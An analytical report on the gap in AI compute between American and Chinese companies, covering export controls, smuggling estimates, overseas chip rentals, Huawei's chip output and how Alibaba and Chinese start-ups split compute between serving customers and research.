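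Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the five American companies' holdings grew as fast in 2026, they would end the year with about 37 million H100-equivalents. China's 2 million plus Huawei's output would come to 2.9 million, for a ratio of about thirteen. This rough projection leaves out imports and the smaller Chinese makers, which would have to supply more than 2 million H100-equivalents in one year to keep the ratio at seven. That is about as much as China had acquired from all sources by the end of 2025. The customs-based split that Epoch published in October still gave a ratio of about seven. The true figure for late 2026 is probably between seven and thirteen.

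Individual sites and companies show a similar gap. Epoch AI reported in November that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, also in Inner Mongolia, to serve users. These chips would equal about 80,000 H100s, many times DeepSeek's reported Huawei allocation. But OpenAI's compute has roughly quadrupled in each of the past two years, and another such year would take it to about 7 million H100 equivalents, nearly ninety times the planned cluster.

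MiniMax and Zhipu have also been spending more without catching up. MiniMax's research expenses and cost of sales came to $393 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The same two costs came to about $420 million at Zhipu, which now reports as Z.AI, based on its *Interim Results Announcement* (2026). These amounts include salaries and other items, so they are upper limits on the companies' compute spending. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and was on course for $6 billion in the second. That half-year total would be at least 11 times what MiniMax and Zhipu spent on compute combined. In the third quarter alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure.

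Zhipu also reports that it serves users from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, but it doesn't name the chips. If they were all Ascend 910Cs, they would provide about as much compute as 77,000 H100s. The same number of Baidu's Kunlunxin chips would equal only about 13,000 H100s.

### The gap in years

Compute grows so quickly that even a large gap corresponds to a fairly short delay. If the leader's compute multiplies by the same factor every year, the delay in years is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of that factor. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it grows ninefold in two years, so a tenfold gap is a delay of about two years. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the stock will eventually grow at the same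 rate.

| Gap | Delay if compute triples each year | Delay if it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 1.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 5.0 years |

On the central estimate, China had about as much compute at the end of 2025 as the five American companies had in early 2024. Lin's range corresponds to a delay of about two to four years at the faster rate. OpenAI's history gives a similar result without assuming steady growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 17 times as many two years later. A Chinese laboratory with 100,000 at the end of 2025 would have been two years behind OpenAI.

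This delay measures how long ago the American side had as much compute as China has now. It doesn't measure how long China would need to catch up, because if both countries tripled their compute each year, the ratio between them wouldn't change. To close a sevenfold gap within the three to five years that Li asked about, China's compute would have to grow 4.4- to 5.7-fold every year while America's tripled. Huawei's expected 2026 output would increase China's stock of compute by less than half.

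## What limits the compute Chinese companies can get

Chinese companies can get compute by legally importing foreign chips, buying Chinese or smuggled ones, or renting chips in another country. US export controls restrict all of these routes, but Beijing also held up legal imports for most of 2026, and many Chinese developers could not have afforded as much compute as their American competitors anyway. A rough calculation suggests that without the controls, the same spending would have bought China about twice as much compute by the end of 2025. The American lead would then have been three- to fourfold instead of about sevenfold.

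### Legal imports

The US Commerce Department first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 Washington began requiring licences even for Nvidia's H20. It relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI. On 8 December the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington has approved for China, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

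When Lin spoke on 10 January, the H200 announcement had not yet changed the rules. The Commerce Department still presumed that it would refuse a licence for such a chip, so Alibaba probably had no straightforward way to import any of Nvidia's main AI chips. The department switched to case-by-case review on 15 January, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters then had to show that American customers had enough supply, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, adds that exports could not exceed half the computing power that American customers received.

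Beijing was the larger obstacle for the rest of the year. It had given DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent conditional approval to buy some H200s, as Liu noted, but few arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

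About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026), a Russian technology site's account of a Reuters report, says Beijing had not approved large-scale imports even though Chinese technology companies badly wanted the chips. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so the chips in Hong Kong equalled nearly a third of all the compute in China at the start of the year. Beijing could have released them at any time. It was apparently weighing the immediate need for chips against its aim of self-reliance, which depends on Chinese chipmakers having customers.

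Prices on the mainland suggest a severe shortage. In October a university's procurement notice listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or more than $60,000. EconoTimes found a quote for an eight-chip server at about three times the price a year earlier, but could not confirm that anyone had paid it.

### Chips made in China

An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory that feeds them data. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. In China, Huawei designs the leading AI chips and SMIC makes most of the new logic dies. CXMT is the main Chinese company starting to produce HBM. Export controls affect both logic dies and HBM.

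SMIC is limited by lithography, which Yao had named as a bottleneck at the summit. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. SMIC therefore uses older machines and prints fine patterns in several passes, which costs more and slows production. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses to make Nvidia's Rubin chips.

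Designers can partly compensate with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. For the Ascend 950 in 2026, Huawei reduced the size of each die to about 400 square millimetres, probably because it could no longer rely on TSMC. In 2024, Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through a shell company, despite the controls.

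Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got most of them and will use up the last in 2026. It estimates Huawei's output for the year by working out how many chips each supply of memory could support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
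|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips make up the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei. Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM, and about a third rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied. Epoch AI's smuggling figures are speculative because it infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, but the total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's target.

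Epoch AI uses an outside estimate that CXMT will go from devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Much of that growth will only replace the foreign stockpile. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026. Other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon and Baidu, will compete for the same memory, so part of their growth will come from using memory that Huawei would otherwise have used.

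The outlook for 2030 is better, which matters because Li asked about a period ending between 2029 and 2031. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about memory. Nvidia would still have made roughly six to eight times as many in 2028.

More money would not quickly remove these limits. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, based on orders it already had. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Liu that Chinese developers who turn to domestic chips "can't get the volume." The software for domestic chips is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even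 with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

### Smuggling

Smugglers typically order chips through a company outside China that looks like an ordinary customer, then send them on to Chinese brokers. Selling the chips inside China is legal. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 combines two methods, one for each end of this trade.

The first method starts with indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, were diverted. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres appeared to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. Epoch AI discounts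 the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales up the result, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, and gets a median of about 530,000.

For the second method, Epoch AI multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists' reports suggest there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that buyers obtained without a broker, Epoch AI gets a total of about 700,000.

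The agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, because each has a 90% interval whose top is nine or ten times its bottom. The intervals would probably have overlapped even if one method were badly wrong. The detection rate is especially uncertain. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also acknowledges that combining the results by averaging random draws from each method raises the median and narrows the interval. The true figure could easily be half or double the central estimate.

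Later evidence also points to a large trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The research group C4ADS (2026) found much smaller purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into larger contracts.

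Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Large orders also attract attention. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company triggered an inspection by Nvidia. A developer planning a large training cluster can't easily depend on smuggled chips, and the recent prosecutions may have reduced the supply.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use chips abroad that it could not import, but it could not easily own them there. In May, the Commerce Department confirmed that sending advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary had required a licence since 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Malaysian or Japanese company could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese companies.

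Chinese companies rented chips abroad on a large scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Chinese customers often signed contracts of five to seven years. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s, equivalent to roughly 35,000 H100s.

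No one knows how much US compute Chinese companies rent through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper bound, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, subtracts chips sold to China, chips sold to companies that don't run clouds and the compute set aside for American AI laboratories, then makes further adjustments. The result is everything on the rental market, so China could be using that much only if nobody else were renting. The lower bound is the sum of deals reported by journalists. King thinks the actual figure is close to this lower bound, and ChinaTalk's estimate is fairly similar, at about a million. Either of these lower figures would add substantially to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents inside China.

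The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the department's export bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American.

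The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and it takes only about 760 H100s to reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

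The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which should spare some of ByteDance's and Alibaba's rented chips. It doesn't ban other rentals outright, so its effect will depend on how many licences the department grants. The market seems to expect few. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting a B300 fell 7% in the weeks after the end of October.

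Moonshot is one of the most exposed companies. It rents the compute it trains on and favours overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Unnamed sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that Moonshot expected to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it lost all its overseas compute. If each release needs a fixed amount of compute, a doubled interval implies that Moonshot would lose about half its compute. But Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful while the department is still taking comments.

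According to the same report, Zhipu missed its November target for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5. One source attributed the delay partly to American developers' success in preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The rule was too recent to have caused much of the delay, but the source said it could push the release into 2027.

### Money

Even with unrestricted access to chips, Chinese companies would have to pay for them. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and provides as much compute as about 2.5 H100s, which works out to $16,000 per H100-equivalent. At the end of 2025, China had about 12 million fewer H100-equivalents than the five largest American owners. Buying that many would cost nearly $200 billion, not including buildings or electricity.

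Alibaba's plans are large by Chinese standards but well short of those of leading US companies. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is about $18 billion a year for the whole company, slightly more than OpenAI spent on compute alone in 2025. In September 2026 Alibaba said it expected to have more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2032 (Chan, 2026, *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'*). SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026 and aimed to have more than 10 in 2027, about half of Alibaba's target but five years sooner.

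Chip sales suggest a similar difference between the countries. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, which would cost about $236 billion at $40,000 each. If 72% of them went to the United States, matching its share of all AI compute since 2022, American buyers would spend about $170 billion. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, expected $12 billion in chip sales. The comparison exaggerates the difference in willingness to spend, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand and Chinese companies also buy from other suppliers.

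The start-ups are much poorer than Alibaba. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Jenny Xiao, a venture investor, told Liu that Chinese consumers and businesses do not pay for software, and that business customers often demand costly customisation. Chinese start-ups also have fewer investors to turn to. Xiao thought this was why Zhipu and MiniMax listed so early, since selling shares to the public was the easiest way to keep funding their losses.

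### Controls or capital

One way to separate the effect of export controls from that of spending is to estimate what Chinese companies could have bought with the same money without the controls. The clearest case is the H20, on which they spent almost $18 billion before Washington required licences. The chips they received had the combined peak speed of about 220,000 H100s. At about $25,000 each, the manufacturer's price for H100s in Epoch AI's smuggling cases, the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s.

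The same reasoning applies to the other chips in China. Buyers of smuggled chips could have avoided the markup. Huawei's 950DT has half the speed of an H100 and an assumed price of $20,000, so its compute costs about 2.5 times as much as the B300's.

| Chips in China at the end of 2025 | Actual H100-equivalents | What the same money might have bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 220,000 | 720,000 |
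| Other legal imports | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 1.0–1.3 million |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 1.8 million |
| Total | 1.8 million | 3.8–4.1 million |

On these figures, export controls roughly halved the compute China got for its money, and the remaining three- to fourfold gap came from lower spending. The Huawei row is the least reliable because it applies 2026 prices to older chips. The H20 row also overstates the loss for companies that serve users, because the H20 is much better at inference than its peak speed suggests.

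But controls also reduced spending, which this method doesn't count. Alibaba could not install servers fast enough to fill all its customers' orders, and companies don't budget for chips they can't get. The H200s in Hong Kong are another sign that large Chinese companies have money for more chips than they receive, although Beijing is responsible for that delay. Controls probably explain more than a factor of two for companies like Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

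The rental market is the best evidence that capital matters. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent any number of Blackwell chips abroad, yet they were probably using only about a tenth of the compute on the market. If chips had been the only thing they lacked, they would presumably have rented more. Some may have held back because they feared the US government would ban such rentals, or because they didn't want to commit to renting for five years or more. Still, MiniMax and Zhipu together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic did in 2025, and a Malaysian data centre would have charged them about the same as any other customer.

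The main limit was therefore probably capital for the start-ups and access to chips for the largest companies, including Lin's employer. The November rule makes access more important for both. A start-up that raised money in early 2026 could spend it on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Japan. From mid-February 2027, a start-up that wants the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s at one site will have to find a provider with an American licence or compete with Alibaba and ByteDance for the chips inside China.

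## How serving customers competes with research for compute

Lin argued that serving customers takes up most of the compute on the Chinese side, while American companies put a huge amount of theirs into research. His claim is plausible for Alibaba, which sells computing power to other companies and had more orders than it could fill for much of 2026. It does not hold for MiniMax and Zhipu, which spend most of their compute on research. At the national level, serving customers probably makes the gap in research compute only slightly wider than the sevenfold gap in total compute.

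### What delivery covers

Lin did not define "delivery." In the narrow sense, it means inference for Bailian's paying customers, the Qwen app and Alibaba's own services. It may also include the servers that Alibaba Cloud rents to other companies.

Lin may also have been thinking of models his team trained to suit customers. In ChinaTalk's translation of his keynote, he says much of Qwen's business is closely related to Alibaba Cloud's customers. The team supplied them with embeddings, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning, and with guardrails, which screen out harmful content. Phone makers told Lin that one Qwen model was too big for them and another too small, so his team made one in between. Although an accountant would count that training as research, Lin might well have called it delivery. Geopolitechs summarises his complaint as compute "mostly used to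 deliver on current projects", which fits this broader sense of delivery.

The Qwen app added to the load. Alibaba launched it in November 2025 and said it had more than 300 million monthly users by February. That month Chinese technology companies spent heavily on Lunar New Year promotions, and The Wire China (2026) describes delivery drivers and bubble tea shops struggling with orders from Qwen users. On 13 February the market regulator told Alibaba, Tencent and others to restrain their promotions because it feared a price war. The promotions came a month after Lin described the compute shortage, so they can't have caused it, but they probably made it worse.

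The app is also expensive to run. 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, reports that Alibaba's division for model research and AI applications lost 10.5 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) on revenue of 4.4 billion in the quarter to September 2026, compared with a loss of 3.4 billion a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the larger loss to investment in AI capabilities and the rising cost of inference for the Qwen app, but didn't say how much each contributed. The division includes both activities that Lin contrasted, research and serving customers, and its results don't show which gets more resources.

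### Demand and prices in 2026

Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word*, cites a government figure that puts Chinese demand for inference at 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. That is a 1,400-fold increase in a little over two years. Providers can't have added 1,400 times as many chips, so most of the increase must have come from models that need less compute per token, better software and chips that previously did other work. The figure shows that demand has grown very fast, but it is a poor measure of the compute used to meet it.

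Alibaba's own statements are more useful and describe a persistent shortage. The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Reports AI-driven Cloud Growth as Agent Workloads Rise* quotes Wu as saying "there isn't a single card on our servers that is idle". In August, management told analysts that demand would continue to exceed supply and that the industry expected the shortage of AI compute to last until at least 2030, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Management had an incentive to say this because it was defending its heavy spending on servers, but customers were behaving as if the shortage were real.

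Alibaba Cloud raised prices by up to 34% in March, and Gordon reports that Zhipu and Baidu raised theirs too. By August, Alibaba was telling analysts that it could get better prices from new customers, and from existing ones when they renewed. It had also deliberately cut back its low-margin business. These measures ration chips by price, because the customers willing to pay least give theirs up first.

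Revenue from Alibaba's outside cloud customers kept growing despite the higher prices, rising 64% in the quarter to September, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. Part of that increase must come from the higher prices, so the compute those customers used probably grew by less than 64%.

Wu expects cloud revenue to grow more slowly in 2027. He set a growth target of 30% to 45%, compared with 53% in the latest quarter, and blamed new export controls and uncertain supplies. He also said that Alibaba might scale back its long-term plans to build data centres. If growth in supply slows but growth in demand doesn't, researchers and customers will compete harder for the same chips.

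### Why delivery is hard to cut

Alibaba can't easily take chips away from its customers. A company that has built a product on Qwen needs the model to be available at all hours and would move to a competitor if it weren't. Some customers have also paid in advance, which gives them a firm claim on scarce chips. Management told analysts in August that prepayments for computing were one way to finance the expansion.

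When Alibaba uses a server for research, it also gives up the income the server would earn from customers. Management said its AI equipment typically pays for itself within three years. On that basis, a year of experiments on a server costs the company about a third of the server's purchase price in lost gross profit.

Wu wants paying customers to keep the chips busy even at quiet times, such as the middle of the night, when researchers might hope to use them. In MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q2 2026 Earnings Report* (2025), a transcript of the November 2025 call, he says the key for Bailian is to run each server at full capacity 24 hours a day.

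The Qwen app would be cheaper to cut because it brings in so little money. But Alibaba would risk losing users to ByteDance's competing app, Doubao, which had 100 million daily users over the Lunar New Year holiday. Alibaba instead reduced the Qwen app's marketing, which helped narrow the division's loss in the quarter to June.

Management still said that research mattered. On the November call, Wu said he ranked training first because Alibaba needed better models to win customers and find more valuable uses for its servers. But when an analyst asked in August how the company divided its capital spending among its services, including training, management gave no breakdown. It said it expected the division's losses to shrink, partly through more efficient model training, so research was evidently under pressure to save money too.

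### How the two disadvantages multiply

Lin described one disadvantage in total compute and another in the share left for research. If C₁ and C₂ are the total compute of the American and Chinese sides, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares they spend on serving customers, then:

research compute ratio = (C₁ / C₂) × (1 − s₁) / (1 − s₂)

If the American side has ten times as much compute and spends 30% of it on serving, while the Chinese side spends 80% of its own, the American side has 70% left for research and the Chinese side 20%. The research gap is then 10 × 0.7 / 0.2, or 35-fold. These shares are illustrative, since Lin gave no percentages and "the vast majority" could mean anything from about 80% to 95%.

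The exact figure matters a great deal. The table keeps the American serving share at 30% and varies the Chinese one.

| Chinese share spent on serving (illustrative) | Research gap if total compute differs 7-fold | Research gap if total compute differs 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 10 times | 14 times |
| 80% | 25 times | 35 times |
| 90% | 49 times | 70 times |
| 95% | 98 times | 140 times |

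When a company uses nearly all its compute to serve customers, small changes in that share have large effects on research. Going from 90% to 95% halves the compute left over. Conversely, if a company that spends 90% of its compute on serving makes inference efficient enough to need 10% less compute, it frees 9% of its total, which could nearly double what its researchers have.

The share of compute the American side spends on serving also matters, though less. If it were 60% instead of 30%, the 35-fold gap in the example would fall to 20-fold.

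### What companies spend on research and serving

Figures are available for two American and two Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending in 2024, and a separate Epoch AI analysis covers the other three. The figures cover different periods, so the shares are easier to compare than the amounts.

| Company | Period | Research and training | Serving | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
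| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Zhipu | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The American figures are less certain because they come from press reports of internal documents. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training and recorded another $1 billion for research, whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. For Anthropic, Epoch AI started from projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion.

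Both American serving shares are also too low in one respect, because they leave out the inference that Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud companies run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that including it would have added about 25% to each laboratory's compute in 2025. That would raise Anthropic's serving share to about 52%. The same adjustment would raise OpenAI's 2024 share to about 41%, though the true addition for that year may have been different.

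The Chinese figures come from the two companies' listing documents. Dolphin Research's *Minimax and Zhipu* (2026) explains that both companies book training compute as a research expense and inference compute as a cost of sales. Training compute accounts for more than half of their total spending, including salaries.

MiniMax and Zhipu both spend a smaller share of their compute budgets on serving customers than Anthropic does, which is the opposite of what Lin described. Their disadvantage in research compute is therefore smaller than their disadvantage in total compute. At the rates for the periods in the table, the two companies would together have spent about $555 million on research compute in all of 2025. Anthropic spent about seven times as much on research compute and 11 times as much on compute overall.

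The broader sense of delivery doesn't change the result much. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models used 23% of research compute at MiniMax, 12% at Zhipu and 10% at OpenAI. The rest went on experiments, generating data and training models that the companies never released. If all the final runs counted as delivery, MiniMax would still have devoted about 61% of its compute to research and Zhipu about 84%. Some of the experiments presumably served customers' needs too, but those experiments would have to make up most of the total before Lin's description fitted either company.

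Zhipu's 5% probably understates how much its customers use its models. The company sells mainly to businesses and state bodies, some of which may run the models on their own machines.

### Cloud companies and laboratories

The squeeze Lin described may therefore be particular to large technology companies that have a laboratory and many other uses for their chips. MiniMax and Zhipu are customers of such companies. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud providers, and Zhipu rents most of the research compute it uses. Some of the work a cloud provider counts as delivery can thus be another company's research. 饶 reports that AI laboratories' training and inference were among the sources of growth in Alibaba's AI revenue in the September quarter. Chips that Alibaba rents to another Chinese laboratory are unavailable to Qwen but remain available for Chinese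 research.

American technology companies divide their compute in the same way. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including those used for inference, or roughly a third of the 5 million Google owned. Outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025 went to systems that choose posts and advertisements.

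Google is a fairer comparison for Alibaba than OpenAI, which rents most of its compute and has no cloud business to supply. If Alibaba had a tenth of Google's compute and used 80% of it for delivery, Google would have at most 16 times as much for research, not 35 times. Lin was right that OpenAI could use its compute more freely than his team could, but this was partly because he worked for a company with a cloud business. A researcher at Google might have had a similar complaint.

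A rough calculation also suggests that serving customers widens the gap only modestly. The five leading American laboratories were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 43% of what the five largest American owners held. If they spent 60% to 70% of that on research, in line with OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts, research would take 26% to 30% of the American total. Nick Corvino estimates that training accounts for 23% of Chinese demand for compute. The sevenfold gap in total compute would then become an eight- or ninefold gap in research compute.

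This calculation depends on Corvino's guesses about how often Chinese laboratories train models. If he left out many of their experiments, the Chinese research share would be higher and the gap smaller. The American figure omits research outside the five laboratories, and including it would make the gap larger. Chinese research would have to take only 5% or 6% of the country's compute for the research gap to reach 35-fold. MiniMax and Zhipu are too small to rule that out, though nothing else suggests it.

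Corvino's figure also implies that 77% of China's AI compute goes to uses other than training, which is close to what Lin said. His description may therefore have been accurate for China as well as for Alibaba. His comparison with the US is weaker, because most American compute also goes to customers and other products.

### What customers give back

Serving customers takes compute from research, but customers also help pay for compute, which the formula leaves out. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. That growth makes it easier to pay for compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

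A company can use a growing share of its compute to serve customers and still have more for research. For example, if a company splits its compute evenly between the two and customers' payments allow it to double its total, it can use 70% of the new total for customers and still have 20% more compute for research than before.

The Chinese start-ups have benefited much less from this effect. In the periods in the table, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and Zhipu $27 million. After paying for inference, each could cover only about a tenth of its research compute, before salaries and other costs, while Anthropic could cover 44%. The start-ups' low serving shares are partly a sign of weakness. They had plenty of compute left for research because they had few paying customers, and investors covered most of the cost.

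Alibaba is in a better position. Its cloud division made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan in the quarter to September, enough to cover more than four-fifths of the loss in its division for research and applications. But Alibaba can't turn income into compute as easily as OpenAI can, because export controls and limited Chinese production restrict the chips it can buy. An American laboratory that needs more compute for customers can try to rent it without reducing its researchers' share. Alibaba is more likely to have to choose between customers and research, at least in the short term. This is the strongest version of Lin's argument, and it concerns the supply of chips more than the burden of serving customers.

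Customers can also supply data. Dolphin Research expects AI companies to rely more on data from rapid real-world deployment, since they have largely exhausted public text. By August, 250 million people had first tried shopping with AI through the Qwen app, and their failed requests would show Alibaba what to improve. No published figures show how much this has helped its models. Alibaba can also get some useful feedback without using its own chips. Lin said in his keynote that Qwen began supporting many more languages after Korean developers told him the model didn't understand Korean. Outsiders can discover that kind of weakness by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

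American companies are short of compute as well. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still would not meet demand. By May the price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one data centre and part of another from SpaceX, which has a competing AI laboratory. That is more than twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

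These shortages don't reduce the American lead in total compute, but they may have reduced the share that goes to research. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which implies revenue of $4 billion to $5 billion for the quarter. If serving customers had still cost 60% of revenue, it would have used $2.4 billion to $3 billion of the roughly $3 billion that Anthropic spent on compute, leaving little or nothing for research. The cost per dollar of revenue was probably lower than in 2025, but unless it fell by at least half, the share of compute used to serve customers must have risen. Anthropic then doubled its compute spending the next quarter, which Alibaba could not do.

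## Whether scarcity can produce better methods

Lin hoped that a shortage of compute might push Chinese laboratories toward better methods, a point that most reports of his answer left out. Chinese laboratories have found several ways to get more from their chips, but American laboratories can adopt most of these methods, so the methods probably don't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Distillation helps the side with less compute more, but mainly to catch up. Alibaba has also begun training Qwen on its own chips, a step toward the joint design of models and chips that Lin wanted.

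### Rich and poor laboratories

Lin thought scarcity made laboratories fit their algorithms to their infrastructure, because they couldn't make up for an inefficient algorithm by adding chips. In Geopolitechs' translation, he says this need to economise "might be a blessing in disguise."

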